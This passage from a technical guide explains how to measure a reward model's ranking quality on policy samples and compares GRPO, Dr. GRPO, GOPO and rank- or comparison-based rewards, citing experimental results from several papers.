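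Some of the 2.4-point difference may come from the joint judge's other advantages rather than from comparing the responses side by side. The joint judge received the reference answer and only responses that had passed the check. The independent judge had no reference answer, and its score could reward well-written reasoning even when it led to a wrong answer.

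## Measuring ranking quality before training

The ranking tests for translation did not predict the wrong-language failure, presumably because they contained no English answers to requests for German. Testing a reward model on responses from the policy that it will train makes such surprises less likely. The test has six steps:

1. Sample prompts at random from the training set, and have the policy answer each one with the group size and sampling settings planned for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* used 500 prompts and ten responses to each.
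2. Obtain a reference score, or at least a reference order, for the responses in each group.
3. Score the responses with the reward model exactly as the training code will, including any rounding.
4. Compare the reward model's scores with the reference within each group.
5. Score the same responses again, then score reworded versions of them.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for each result by resampling prompts.

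### Choosing a reference

When a program can check the answer, the result of that check is the best reference. *RLAnything* (2026) applies this rule to reward models for agents that operate a computer. For predictions of whether a task will succeed, the label is the recorded outcome. No program can check the quality of a single step, so a stronger model evaluates each step several times and the majority judgment becomes the label. Majority voting does not remove mistakes that the stronger model makes consistently.

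People are the natural reference for tone or usefulness, but ranking 500 groups of ten responses would take a long time. As a compromise, a stronger scorer can rate the whole sample and people can rate a small part of it. Scores are more useful than a rank order because GRPO also depends on the spacing between rewards. If only an order is available, the developer can assign evenly spaced values to the ranks. The reference also needs to allow ties, since some responses are equally good.

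### What to calculate

| Measurement | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, with ties counted separately | wrong or missing order anywhere in the group | how far apart the scores and true qualities are |
| Share of groups in which all scores tie | prompts that give the policy no reward signal | errors in all other groups |
| Advantage-sign agreement | good responses suppressed and poor ones reinforced | wrong order among responses on the same side of the average |
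| Correlation within the group | outliers, poor spacing and errors between very unequal responses | which responses cause the problem |
| Variance when rescoring the same text | random errors | mistakes that recur every time |
| Variance when scoring reworded text | sensitivity to presentation | mistakes about content |

For pairs where the reference ranks one response above the other, pairwise accuracy is more informative when split into the shares that the reward model ranks correctly, inverts, and ties. A single accuracy figure of 60% would not show whether the remaining pairs are ties or the more damaging inversions.

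A separate count should record how often the reward model gives different scores to responses that the reference rates as equal. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with requests that have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. In GRPO, a group of eight correct answers still gets full-sized advantages if the reward model scores red higher than green.

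Advantage-sign agreement is the share of responses whose advantage has the same sign under the reward model and the reference. Responses near the average change sign easily and matter little, so weighting each response by the size of its reference advantage helps. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) monitors a related quantity during training, the distance the reward model's weights would have to move to flip a sign.

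The correlation is most directly linked to the policy update, because in the simple model the gain from a group equals the step size times the correlation times the standard deviation of true quality. The average correlation across groups, weighted by that standard deviation and with tied groups counted as zero, estimates the share of the possible gain that the reward model preserves. For example, if one group has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.2, and another has 0.5 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.55 but the weighted average is 0.34, because the reward model does worse in the group with more to gain. For Dr. GRPO, the covariance between the two sets of scores replaces the correlation.

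Confidence intervals must treat the prompt as the unit of sampling. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but one misjudged response can affect nine of them. If a scorer ranks ten responses at random, its accuracy in a group has a standard deviation of 12.4 points, whereas 45 independent coin tosses would give 7.5. Over 500 prompts, the 95% interval is about ±1.1 points instead of ±0.7, and it widens further if the reward model does better on some prompts than on others. A bootstrap over prompts accounts for both effects. It draws 500 prompts with replacement, keeps all the responses to each, recalculates accuracy, and repeats this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two reward models, the bootstrap uses the same draws for both and calculates an interval for the difference.

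### Rescoring and rewording

Zheng and colleagues' study of travel plans is a good template for the rewording test. They adapted each of five real requests to parties of two, three, five and eight travellers, then prepared a good, a medium and a poor plan for each version, making 60 plans in total. A language model then extracted the facts of each plan, such as times, prices and whose wishes it met, into a structured record.

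Each plan had 55 variants, five from each of eleven families. Some families changed the order in which the travellers were discussed, while others paraphrased the text or turned prose into lists. Fixed rules produced some variants, and a language model wrote the rest from the record so that no facts would change. Three judges scored each variant once and the original plan five times, with random sampling turned off. The table shows the average variance of their 1-to-10 scores.

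| Travellers | Medium and good plans, same text | Medium and good plans, reworded | Poor plans, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.10 | 0.25 |

For medium and good plans, rewording caused 1.87 times as much variance with eight travellers as with two, although the variance was highest with five. For Gemini-3-Flash and medium plans alone, the variance grew from 0.25 to 1.67. The scores of poor plans became more stable, probably because they clustered near the bottom of the scale. All these figures come from five requests, so the growth rates are imprecise.

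The type of rewording also affected how much scores varied. Across all plans for eight travellers, reversing the order of cause and effect in explanations gave a score variance of 0.93, while changing spacing and bullet styles gave 0.52. Repeatedly scoring the same text gave 0.34.

The test assumes that all variants of a plan deserve the same score, but Zheng and colleagues did not check this with human raters. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows a way to check paraphrases with little work. The researchers read 40 of 400 paraphrases and found that 39 kept the meaning. The other one answered a prompt with a single correct answer, and the new wording made it wrong. A second model flagged nine of the 400 as possibly invalid. For developers who need more kinds of variant, *reWordBench* (2025) defines 28 transformations and lists the types of prompt that each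 suits.

A Bradley-Terry model normally gives identical text the same score, so only rewording can reveal its instability. Comparing the variance caused by rewording with the variance of scores within a group helps show whether the instability matters for GRPO. If the group variance is 2.2 and rewording alone produces 1.1, about half of the group variance may be noise, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 in the earlier formula for advantage signs. This estimate is rough because deliberate rewordings may differ in presentation more than the policy's own responses do.

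### Fixing the weights before scoring

Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the instability to how judges combine the wishes of several people. A judge that gives one overall grade has to decide how satisfied each traveller would be and whose satisfaction matters most. Rewording a plan can change both decisions. When Gemini-3-Flash stated the weight it gave each traveller, changes in those weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in scores. With eight travellers, these changes moved a score by 14% of a standard deviation on average, and by at least 38% in one case in twenty. That standard deviation is the spread across rewordings of one plan, so the figures do not measure how often different plans in a GRPO group would swap ranks.

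The proposed fix, DecompR, sets the weights before the judge sees any plan. It estimates from the request how difficult each traveller is to satisfy, d_i, and calculates

w_i = exp(d_i/τ) / (exp(d_1/τ) + … + exp(d_n/τ))

where n is the number of travellers and a larger τ makes the weights more equal. The judge scores the plan for each traveller separately, and the reward is the weighted sum. In the researchers' example, difficulties of 5, 1 and 3 with τ = 2 give weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If a plan satisfies these travellers to degrees of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80, its reward is 0.55, compared with 0.72 under equal weights. Neglecting the traveller with the most demanding needs therefore costs more.

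For medium and good plans scored by Gemini-3-Flash, the variance of a single overall grade rose from 0.45 with two travellers to 1.57 with eight. The variance rose from 0.64 to 0.75 with DecompR's weights (τ = 5) and from 0.60 to 0.72 with equal weights. Fixed weights therefore gave more stable scores than the overall grade for eight travellers, but less stable scores for two.

Zheng and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO on 6,000 requests. Training with DecompR raised group utility, a benchmark measure of how well plans serve the party, from 6.17 to 7.07, while training with the overall grade raised it to 6.50. DecompR was also the only one of the four rewards that did not lower the fairness score. Part of its advantage may come from the method's fact-checking tools. Stability alone did not predict the training result. A rubric with fixed weights was almost as stable as DecompR (variance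 of 0.82 versus 0.70), but the policy trained on it reached only 6.31.

### What benchmark scores can predict

Developers can look up a benchmark score without sampling any responses, but benchmark pairs are often easier to order than pairs of the policy's own responses. Suppose the reward model's score for each response equals the response's true quality plus an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The probability of ordering a pair correctly is then Φ(Δ/(σ√2)), where Δ is the difference in quality. This is 92% when Δ = 2σ and 64% when Δ = 0.5σ. A reward model that does very well on a benchmark with clear quality differences can therefore still misorder many pairs in a group of similar responses.

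*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* tested four public reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from many language models, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. The four models ordered 80% to 86% of the dataset's pairs correctly, but only 64% to 76% of pairs sampled from six small policies, with the same prompts and gold reward.

"RewardBench 2" is harder than the original RewardBench and has four responses to most prompts instead of two. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The quality of the chosen responses correlated strongly with the reward models' scores on "RewardBench 2" (0.87).

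The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO using 17 different reward models. Very low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO, or when it started from a different model than the policy did. The second mismatch had the stronger effect, even though the two starting models, Llama Instruct and Tulu, share a Llama base model. In that case, reward models with top scores often failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

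Malik and colleagues score generative judges on this benchmark either by having them rate each response alone or by having them choose among all four, and they report the better result. A judge's reported score may therefore come from comparing responses, so a developer who plans to use independent scoring in GRPO needs to check which method produced it.

Other studies found weak links between benchmark scores and training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a negative correlation between the two for the first RewardBench among the best reward models. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges had similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The reward rose steadily during training with either judge, but one policy improved on separate tests while the other collapsed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reported a higher correlation with PPO results than other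 benchmarks achieve, though it concerns how well responses suit an individual user's preferences.

Accuracy alone predicts training gains poorly, even when it is measured on the training prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* compared 13 reward models on four policies, using RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other responses but does not divide by the standard deviation. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. The researchers then stopped counting an inversion as an error if every dispreferred response scored below the policy's average, since the update would not normally reinforce those responses. This usually improved the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4.

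The same paper explains how a wrong score can speed up learning. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the mediocre response is initially much more probable than the best one, training on the true rewards first concentrates the policy on the mediocre response, and progress can stall there. A proxy reward that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this delay.

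An experiment with GRPO found a similar effect. Each prompt imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the initial policy, giving half credit for meeting it could lead the policy to learn to meet only that one. Rewarding only responses that met both could teach the policy to meet both, although the result varied with the pair of constraints.

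### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Accuracy also ignores how widely the reward model spreads its scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* analyses this for training with exact gradients and very small steps. Let V be the variance of the proxy scores across the initial policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the mean reward on any prompt by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

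V^(−1/3)

This holds for both the proxy and the true reward. If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer, because nearly equal scores produce a small gradient and the proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly afterwards. Since the result gives only a minimum time, a high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

A second theorem shows that a policy can learn more slowly from a more accurate reward model. It assumes a policy with a separate logit for each response, like the simple model used earlier. One reward model orders every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, so learning can take arbitrarily long. Another gives a single good response a score of 1 and the rest scores close to zero, in almost entirely the wrong order. The true reward rises much faster with the second model because probability moves to the good response. Both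 reward models are extreme constructions, and the theorem does not imply that learning from accurate reward models is usually slow.

To test the theory, the researchers trained five Bradley-Terry reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They varied the share of training prompts whose preference pairs came from the policy itself instead of the dataset. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. They also built a sixth reward model with perfect ranking but little variance by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts.

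| Reward model | Variance within prompts | Accuracy on the policy's pairs (%) | Accuracy on the dataset's pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own pairs for all prompts | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| For 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| For 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| For 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| For none | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM, the gold reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

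The researchers first rescaled each model's scores to the same overall standard deviation. A variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the total variance is among responses to the same prompt, and the rest is between prompts.

A developer who compared models only on the dataset's pairs would pick the Bradley-Terry model that did worst on the policy's own responses. The researchers found that such models trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Training with the model that had compressed scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models.

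After one epoch of RLOO, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's pairs and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's pairs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow. In four repeats with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation between variance and the gain in gold reward was only 0.26 to 0.41.

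### How the result changes under GRPO

The theorems concern rewards that the algorithm does not standardise, and the main experiments used RLOO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any rescaling of the scores for one prompt. Except for the effect of a small constant in the denominator, the model with compressed scores would give the same advantages as ArmoRM, so the main example of an accurate reward model that trains a policy slowly does not apply to GRPO. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size, which is larger for prompts whose scores vary less. Dr. GRPO keeps the scale of the scores, so the warning about low variance still applies to it.

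Dividing by the group's standard deviation can't help when nearly all responses receive exactly the same score. A third theorem considers reward models that give one response a high score and all others the same low score, and shows that which reward model is better depends on the initial policy. If the policy produces the high-scoring response once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain it, and every response in the remaining groups has zero advantage. For GRPO, the share of groups whose responses all have the same score is therefore a more useful warning than low variance.

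The researchers repeated one experiment with GRPO, using the four public reward models. The table shows results for a policy with one billion parameters.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Variance within prompts | Accuracy on the policy's pairs (%) | Gold gain, RLOO | Gold gain, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.405 | 70.0 | 0.176 | 0.131 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.528 | 70.0 | 0.148 | 0.067 |
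| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.544 | 70.5 | 0.173 | 0.101 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.549 | 63.9 | 0.108 | 0.080 |

Under GRPO, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain. The top two models in the table ordered the same share of pairs correctly, but one produced almost twice the gain of the other, so accuracy did not explain the result either. The researchers sampled only two responses per prompt, so GRPO's advantages depended only on which response scored higher. Larger groups may behave differently. For another policy of about the same size, the four gains ranged only from 0.274 to 0.290.

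A small spread in rewards can still harm GRPO if it is mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the group's standard deviation improved both the quality and the diversity of responses when the reward resembled a Bradley-Terry model's. Removing it made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. A developer can estimate whether the spread is mostly noise by comparing the reward variance within groups with the variance from rewording.

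### When the reference shares the reward model's errors

A stronger model used as the reference may make the same mistakes as the reward model. For example, both may rank long answers too highly, especially if they were trained on similar data. Their agreement would then overstate the reward model's accuracy.

Errors in the reference rankings can make a reward model look worse or better than it is. Suppose the reward model orders 75% of pairs correctly and the reference orders 90% correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 70% of pairs, which slightly understates the reward model's accuracy. If the reward model also makes every error that the reference makes, they agree on 85%, which overstates its accuracy by 10 percentage points.

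The choice of gold reward can also change which measurement appears useful. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* repeats the experiment on the 1-billion-parameter policy with a different gold reward. The rank correlation between accuracy on the policy's pairs and the gain in gold reward was 0.03 with ArmoRM and 0.77 with the replacement. Each correlation comes from six reward models, so chance may explain part of the difference.

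A small set of human labels can reveal errors the two models share, but only if it covers some of the pairs on which they agree, not just their disagreements. In the example with 85% agreement, people would reject the models' shared ranking on about 12% of the agreed pairs and side with the reference wherever the models disagree. The reward model's accuracy would then be 0.85 × 0.88, or about 75%.

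With 200 pairs, each from a different prompt, a measured accuracy of 75% has a 95% interval of about ±6 points. This sample is large enough to detect a reference that is wrong on a fifth of the pairs, but too small to choose between reward models whose accuracies differ by two points. A targeted sample can reveal more. If the developer suspects a preference for longer responses, people can judge pairs in which the reward model and the reference both chose the longer one.

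Human labels contain errors too, and people may share the reward model's preference for longer responses. At least two people should judge each pair independently, because frequent disagreement means the pairs have no clear order. For specialist subjects, the labels are useful only if the people judging can recognise a wrong answer.

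## Turning scores into advantages by rank

If a reward model orders responses well but spaces its scores badly, a developer can keep the model and change only the formula that turns its scores into advantages. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) uses only the order of the scores. Both methods still rely on the reward model's order, so neither can correct it when the model ranks a worse response above a better one.

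### Dropping the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO to remove two biases from GRPO. The first is that dividing by the standard deviation of the scores gives extra weight to prompts whose scores hardly vary. The second is that GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, which penalizes each token less in longer wrong answers. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, wrong answers can grow longer over a run. Dr. GRPO divides by the same constant for every response instead of by the response's length.

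In the main test, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and accuracy was no worse. But Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, and the test used no reward model, so it shows little about how dividing by the standard deviation affects learning from noisy scores.

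Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update for a prompt equals the difference between the average gradients of correct and wrong responses, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, multiplies the same difference by the variance. In a group of eight, the GRPO multiplier is 0.50 if four answers are correct and 0.33 if only one is. The Dr. GRPO multipliers are 0.25 and 0.11, so it gives the group with one correct answer less relative weight than GRPO does. On a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the gradient from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled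 on them.

The extra weight on hard prompts can be useful when the rewards are reliable. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) trained two policies with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Average accuracy in mathematics differed by at most 0.3 points between the methods, but on two tests of logic puzzles the larger policy reached 54.3% with GRPO and 49.0% with Dr. GRPO.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows another bias, which remains with or without the division. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time. A group of eight affects the update only if it contains both correct and wrong answers, and on average about 15% of the answers in such groups are correct. This makes the group mean too high, so correct answers to hard problems get too little credit.

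With a learned reward model, the main benefit of Dr. GRPO is that groups with nearly tied scores get small updates. It doesn't help with outliers. If the scores are 10, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, the second-best response still has a negative advantage. The standard deviation of this group's advantages is also 3.4 times that of a group with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, whereas under GRPO the two groups have the same standard deviation. A reward model that occasionally produces extreme scores can therefore let a few prompts dominate a batch.

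### Using only the order

Choi and colleagues designed GOPO for reward models trained on comparisons, whose order they consider more reliable than their score gaps. The best response in a group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. If ρ is a response's rank, with 1 for the best, its advantage is

A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1)/(G − 1)

The table compares the three methods on the earlier outlier case.

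| Response | Score | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.73 | 6.68 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.2 | −0.55 | −2.13 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.1 | −0.58 | −2.23 | −0.67 |
| D | 1.0 | −0.60 | −2.33 | −2.00 |

GOPO makes B's advantage positive again. If the true qualities are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the predicted gain in mean quality rises from 0.88 to 1.67 times the step size. Part of this increase comes from GOPO's larger advantages, which have a root mean square of 1.49 in a group of four, compared with 1 for GRPO. If they were scaled down to GRPO's size, the gain would be 1.12 times the step size, the same as with perfect scores.

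GOPO keeps any ordering errors the reward model makes. When the reward model places the best response last, with scores of 1, 4, 3 and 2, GOPO gives that response an advantage of −2. Because these scores are already evenly spaced, GOPO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by 1.49, and the predicted loss grows from 0.22 times the step size under GRPO to 0.33 times under GOPO.

GOPO also separates two responses by a full rank step in advantage, even when their scores barely differ. GRPO also amplifies small differences when all the scores in a group are close, but it gives two close scores similar advantages if the rest of the group is spread out. For scores of 10, 8.01, 8.00 and 2, GRPO gives the middle two responses advantages of 0.34 and 0.33, while GOPO gives them 0.67 and −0.67. If the scores are accurate, GOPO suppresses an above-average response because of a difference of 0.01. Choi and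 colleagues describe the amplification of small differences as intentional, provided those differences are reliable.

Ties need a separate rule, because the formula assumes that every response has its own rank. If the training code breaks ties by position in the list, four equal scores produce advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, where GRPO would give zeros. The code can avoid this by giving tied responses the average of the advantages for their places. Ties are rare with scalar reward models but common with judges that give whole-number grades. For such judges, *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) proposes a method between raw scores and ranks. It splits each grade into a series of yes-or-no thresholds, such as "at least 7" and "at least 8", to limit how far one noisy grade can distort the group's statistics. Equal grades pass the same thresholds, so they remain tied.

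### The GOPO experiments

Choi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each step used 128 prompts and eight responses per prompt. The tasks included summarising posts and answering chat requests. A Skywork model provided the reward, except in the smallest model's chat run, which used the QRM reward model. GPT-5 then compared responses from the GOPO and GRPO policies after the same number of steps. It picked a winner on each of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the majority decided the result.

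The table shows GOPO's win rates with responses sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The last column shows when the GOPO policy reached the GRPO policy's final score from the reward model on held-out prompts.

| Policy | Task | Average win rate over checkpoints (%) | Final win rate (%) | Steps to match GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | summaries | 55 | 58 | 250 of 500 |
| 1.7B | chat | 51 | 50 | not reported |
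| 4B | summaries | 53 | 54 | 125 of 250 |
| 4B | chat | 53 | 52 | 175 of 250 |
| 8B | summaries | 57 | 54 | 100 of 200 |
| 8B | chat | 53 | 56 | 125 of 200 |

The gain is modest but fairly consistent, and larger for summaries than for chat. The win rate at individual checkpoints ranged from 46% to 62%. The researchers also trained the smallest model to follow instructions and tested it on IFEval, which checks explicit constraints such as length limits. The best checkpoints of both methods scored between 77.9% and 78.5%, a difference too small to be very informative on a test with fewer than 600 prompts.

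### Faster learning or larger steps

GOPO's larger advantages might explain some of these results. Choi and colleagues prove that, if the gradients of different responses are uncorrelated and equally variable, the noise in the policy gradient has a variance proportional to the mean square of the advantages. That mean square is 1 for GRPO, and for GOPO it is

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

In groups of eight, GOPO's mean squared advantage is 1.71 times GRPO's, so its root-mean-square advantage is 31% larger. This ratio of mean squares falls towards 1.33 in very large groups and rises to 4 in groups of two, where GOPO is equivalent to GRPO with doubled advantages.

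Choi and colleagues did not correct for this difference in their experiments, and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for both methods. For the larger models, they stopped training when the GOPO policy reached a set KL distance, then trained the GRPO policy for the same number of steps regardless of its KL distance. They report that KL distance rises faster with GOPO and link this to GOPO's larger gradients.

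If GOPO only moved the policy along the same path 1.31 times as fast, it would match GRPO's final score after 76% of the steps. It needed 50% to 70%, so larger advantages may explain part of the reduction but probably not all of it. The estimate is rough because Adam, the optimizer most developers use for language models, adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients and would cancel much of a uniform increase in gradient size. Larger advantages would still make the KL penalty relatively weaker, letting the policy move further.

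The win rates are also consistent with both policies following a similar path at different speeds. When the GOPO policy first matched the final GRPO policy's reward score, GPT-5 chose the GOPO policy's responses only 50% to 53% of the time. A fairer test would divide GOPO's advantages by 1.31 and compare the two policies at equal KL distance.

Niu and colleagues provide a comparison closer to this. For tasks without a checkable answer, they replace the scores with evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst. GRPO's usual standardisation then turns these rewards into GOPO's advantages, scaled to the size of GRPO's.

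A test on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, compared ranks with raw scores in GRPO, starting from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy that scored 70.9 after supervised training. With a Skywork reward model, using raw scores raised this to 72.9 and using ranks raised it to 73.6. With another reward model, URM, the results were 73.1 and 74.7. Ranks did better in all six categories of writing with both reward models. These differences are between single runs, but they suggest that ranks can help even when the advantages stay the same size.

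Switching to a joint scorer, which Niu and colleagues trained to rank several responses together, made a bigger difference, raising the result to 81.3. Better rankings therefore seem to have mattered more than better spacing, although the joint scorer was also trained on different data.

### Random order among equally correct answers

Niu and colleagues also apply ranks to mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Correct responses always rank above wrong ones. Among correct responses, much shorter ones come first, and the joint scorer orders those of similar length. Each response's reward is its correctness score of 0 or 1 plus a bonus for its rank r:

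0.1 · tanh(r_max/r − 1)

Here tanh is a function that levels off at 1, and r_max is the lowest place in the ranking. The bonus stays below 0.1, so it can't lift a wrong answer above a correct one.

In one control experiment, the researchers ranked correct answers above wrong ones but ordered equally correct answers randomly. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. It also includes two versions from a separate test of the ranking rules, averaged over the same benchmarks.

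| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 36.3 |
| Correct answers first, otherwise random order | 37.5 |
| Correct answers first, then the joint scorer | 37.7 |
| Correct answers first, then length, then the joint scorer | 38.0 |
| Full method without the rule that correct answers come first | 36.4 |

Random order produced 1.2 points of the full method's 1.7-point gain. Niu and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.5 points to the joint scorer's ability to detect differences in quality. But the full method also uses the length rule, and without that rule the joint scorer was only 0.2 points better than random order. Niu and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

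The rank bonuses produce advantages even in groups where every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, which GRPO can't use. This is a more likely cause of the gain from random order than the strict priority for correct answers, which the researchers credit. That priority can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO's rewards of 1 and 0 already put every correct answer above every wrong one. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight on their mathematics dataset are all correct or all wrong. In Niu and colleagues' training on problems of medium difficulty, the share of groups with both correct and wrong answers fell from about 60% to about 40%.

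In a group of four correct answers, the rank bonuses give rewards of 1.10, 1.08, 1.03 and 1.00, which GRPO standardises to advantages of 1.23, 0.63, −0.51 and −1.35. Niu and colleagues then prevent a correct answer's advantage from falling below −0.001, so the update reinforces the first two answers and leaves the other two almost unchanged. Even if the order is random, each correct answer has an expected advantage of 0.47. In a group of wrong answers, a matching cap of 0.001 on advantages means the update suppresses some answers and reinforces none appreciably.

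Niu and colleagues do not say whether the random-order run kept these limits. Without the limits, random advantages in an all-correct group would average zero and add only noise, which would make the 1.2-point gain harder to explain.

Results for different group sizes partly support this explanation. Over eight benchmarks, the full method beat GRPO by 1.0 point with groups of eight, but both scored 55.4% with groups of 16. Larger groups more often contain both correct and wrong answers, so GRPO wastes fewer of them. But with groups of four, where the benefit should be greatest, the full method led by only 0.4 points.

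For checkable tasks, this study is mainly evidence that it helps to learn from groups that GRPO ignores. The writing experiment is better evidence that using ranks helps, because it kept the same reward model and changed only how its scores were used.

### When to keep the sizes of the scores

Score sizes are worth keeping when they reflect differences in true quality. Because shifting or rescaling all the scores doesn't change GRPO's advantages, those advantages are exactly right whenever the scores are an increasing linear function of true quality, as Wang and colleagues note in *RRC*. Converting such scores to ranks discards accurate information. If four responses have true qualities of 10, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, rank advantages scaled to the same overall size as GRPO's keep 79% of the possible gain.

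The loss from using ranks is usually smaller in large groups. If true quality follows a normal distribution, ranks have a correlation of 0.98 with it, so using them loses about 2% of the gain. If quality follows an exponential distribution, where a few responses are far better than the rest, the loss is 13%.

Right-or-wrong rewards should normally not be converted to ranks. If one answer in eight is correct and GOPO ranks the seven wrong ones arbitrarily, the correlation between advantage and correctness is 0.58, compared with 1 for GRPO. Giving the tied answers their average rank restores the correlation to 1, but the resulting advantages are just GRPO's, rescaled.

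With partial credit, the absolute level of a score can also matter. In *The Peril of Preference*, Garg and Venkatesh (2025) point out that GRPO often gives failed attempts positive advantages because they beat a low group average. They propose a baseline that enforces a minimum quality. Ranks can't solve this problem, since GOPO gives the best of eight failed attempts an advantage of 2.

Using only the order of the scores is safer when the gaps between a reward model's scores have no consistent meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a 0.6 gap that reflects a real difference between some responses but not between others. Ranks also prevent one extreme score from determining the sign of every other advantage. But they only help if the order is reliable, including among responses with similar scores.

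A developer can test whether to use ranks by correlating both the reward model's scores and their ranks with the reference, using the groups sampled for measuring ranking quality. If the ranks correlate better, discarding the sizes of the score differences is likely to help. The reference must provide graded scores, because converting a simple order into evenly spaced values would automatically favour ranks.

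## Building rewards from comparisons within the group

Ranks computed from a reward model's scores keep every ordering mistake in those scores. A judge that compares responses directly may order them better, and several recent methods build the whole reward from such comparisons. In the basic version, the judge picks the better response from every pair in the group. GRPO then uses each response's win rate, the fraction of its comparisons that it won, in place of a reward model score.

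Four responses, A to D, form six pairs. If A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D, the win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

Wang and colleagues introduced this method for image generation in *Pref-GRPO*, to stop GRPO from magnifying tiny score gaps between similar images. They report a 5.84% gain on UniGenBench, their benchmark of how well images match prompts, and less of the oversaturation and darkening that score-based training produced.

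One of their explanations is that win rates spread from 0 to 1, so they have a larger variance than clustered scores. This can't matter by itself under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the spread. Any benefit must therefore come from a more reliable ranking. That is plausible, since a judge comparing two images side by side may rank them more reliably than scores that differ only in the second decimal place.

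### How RRC turns verdicts into rewards

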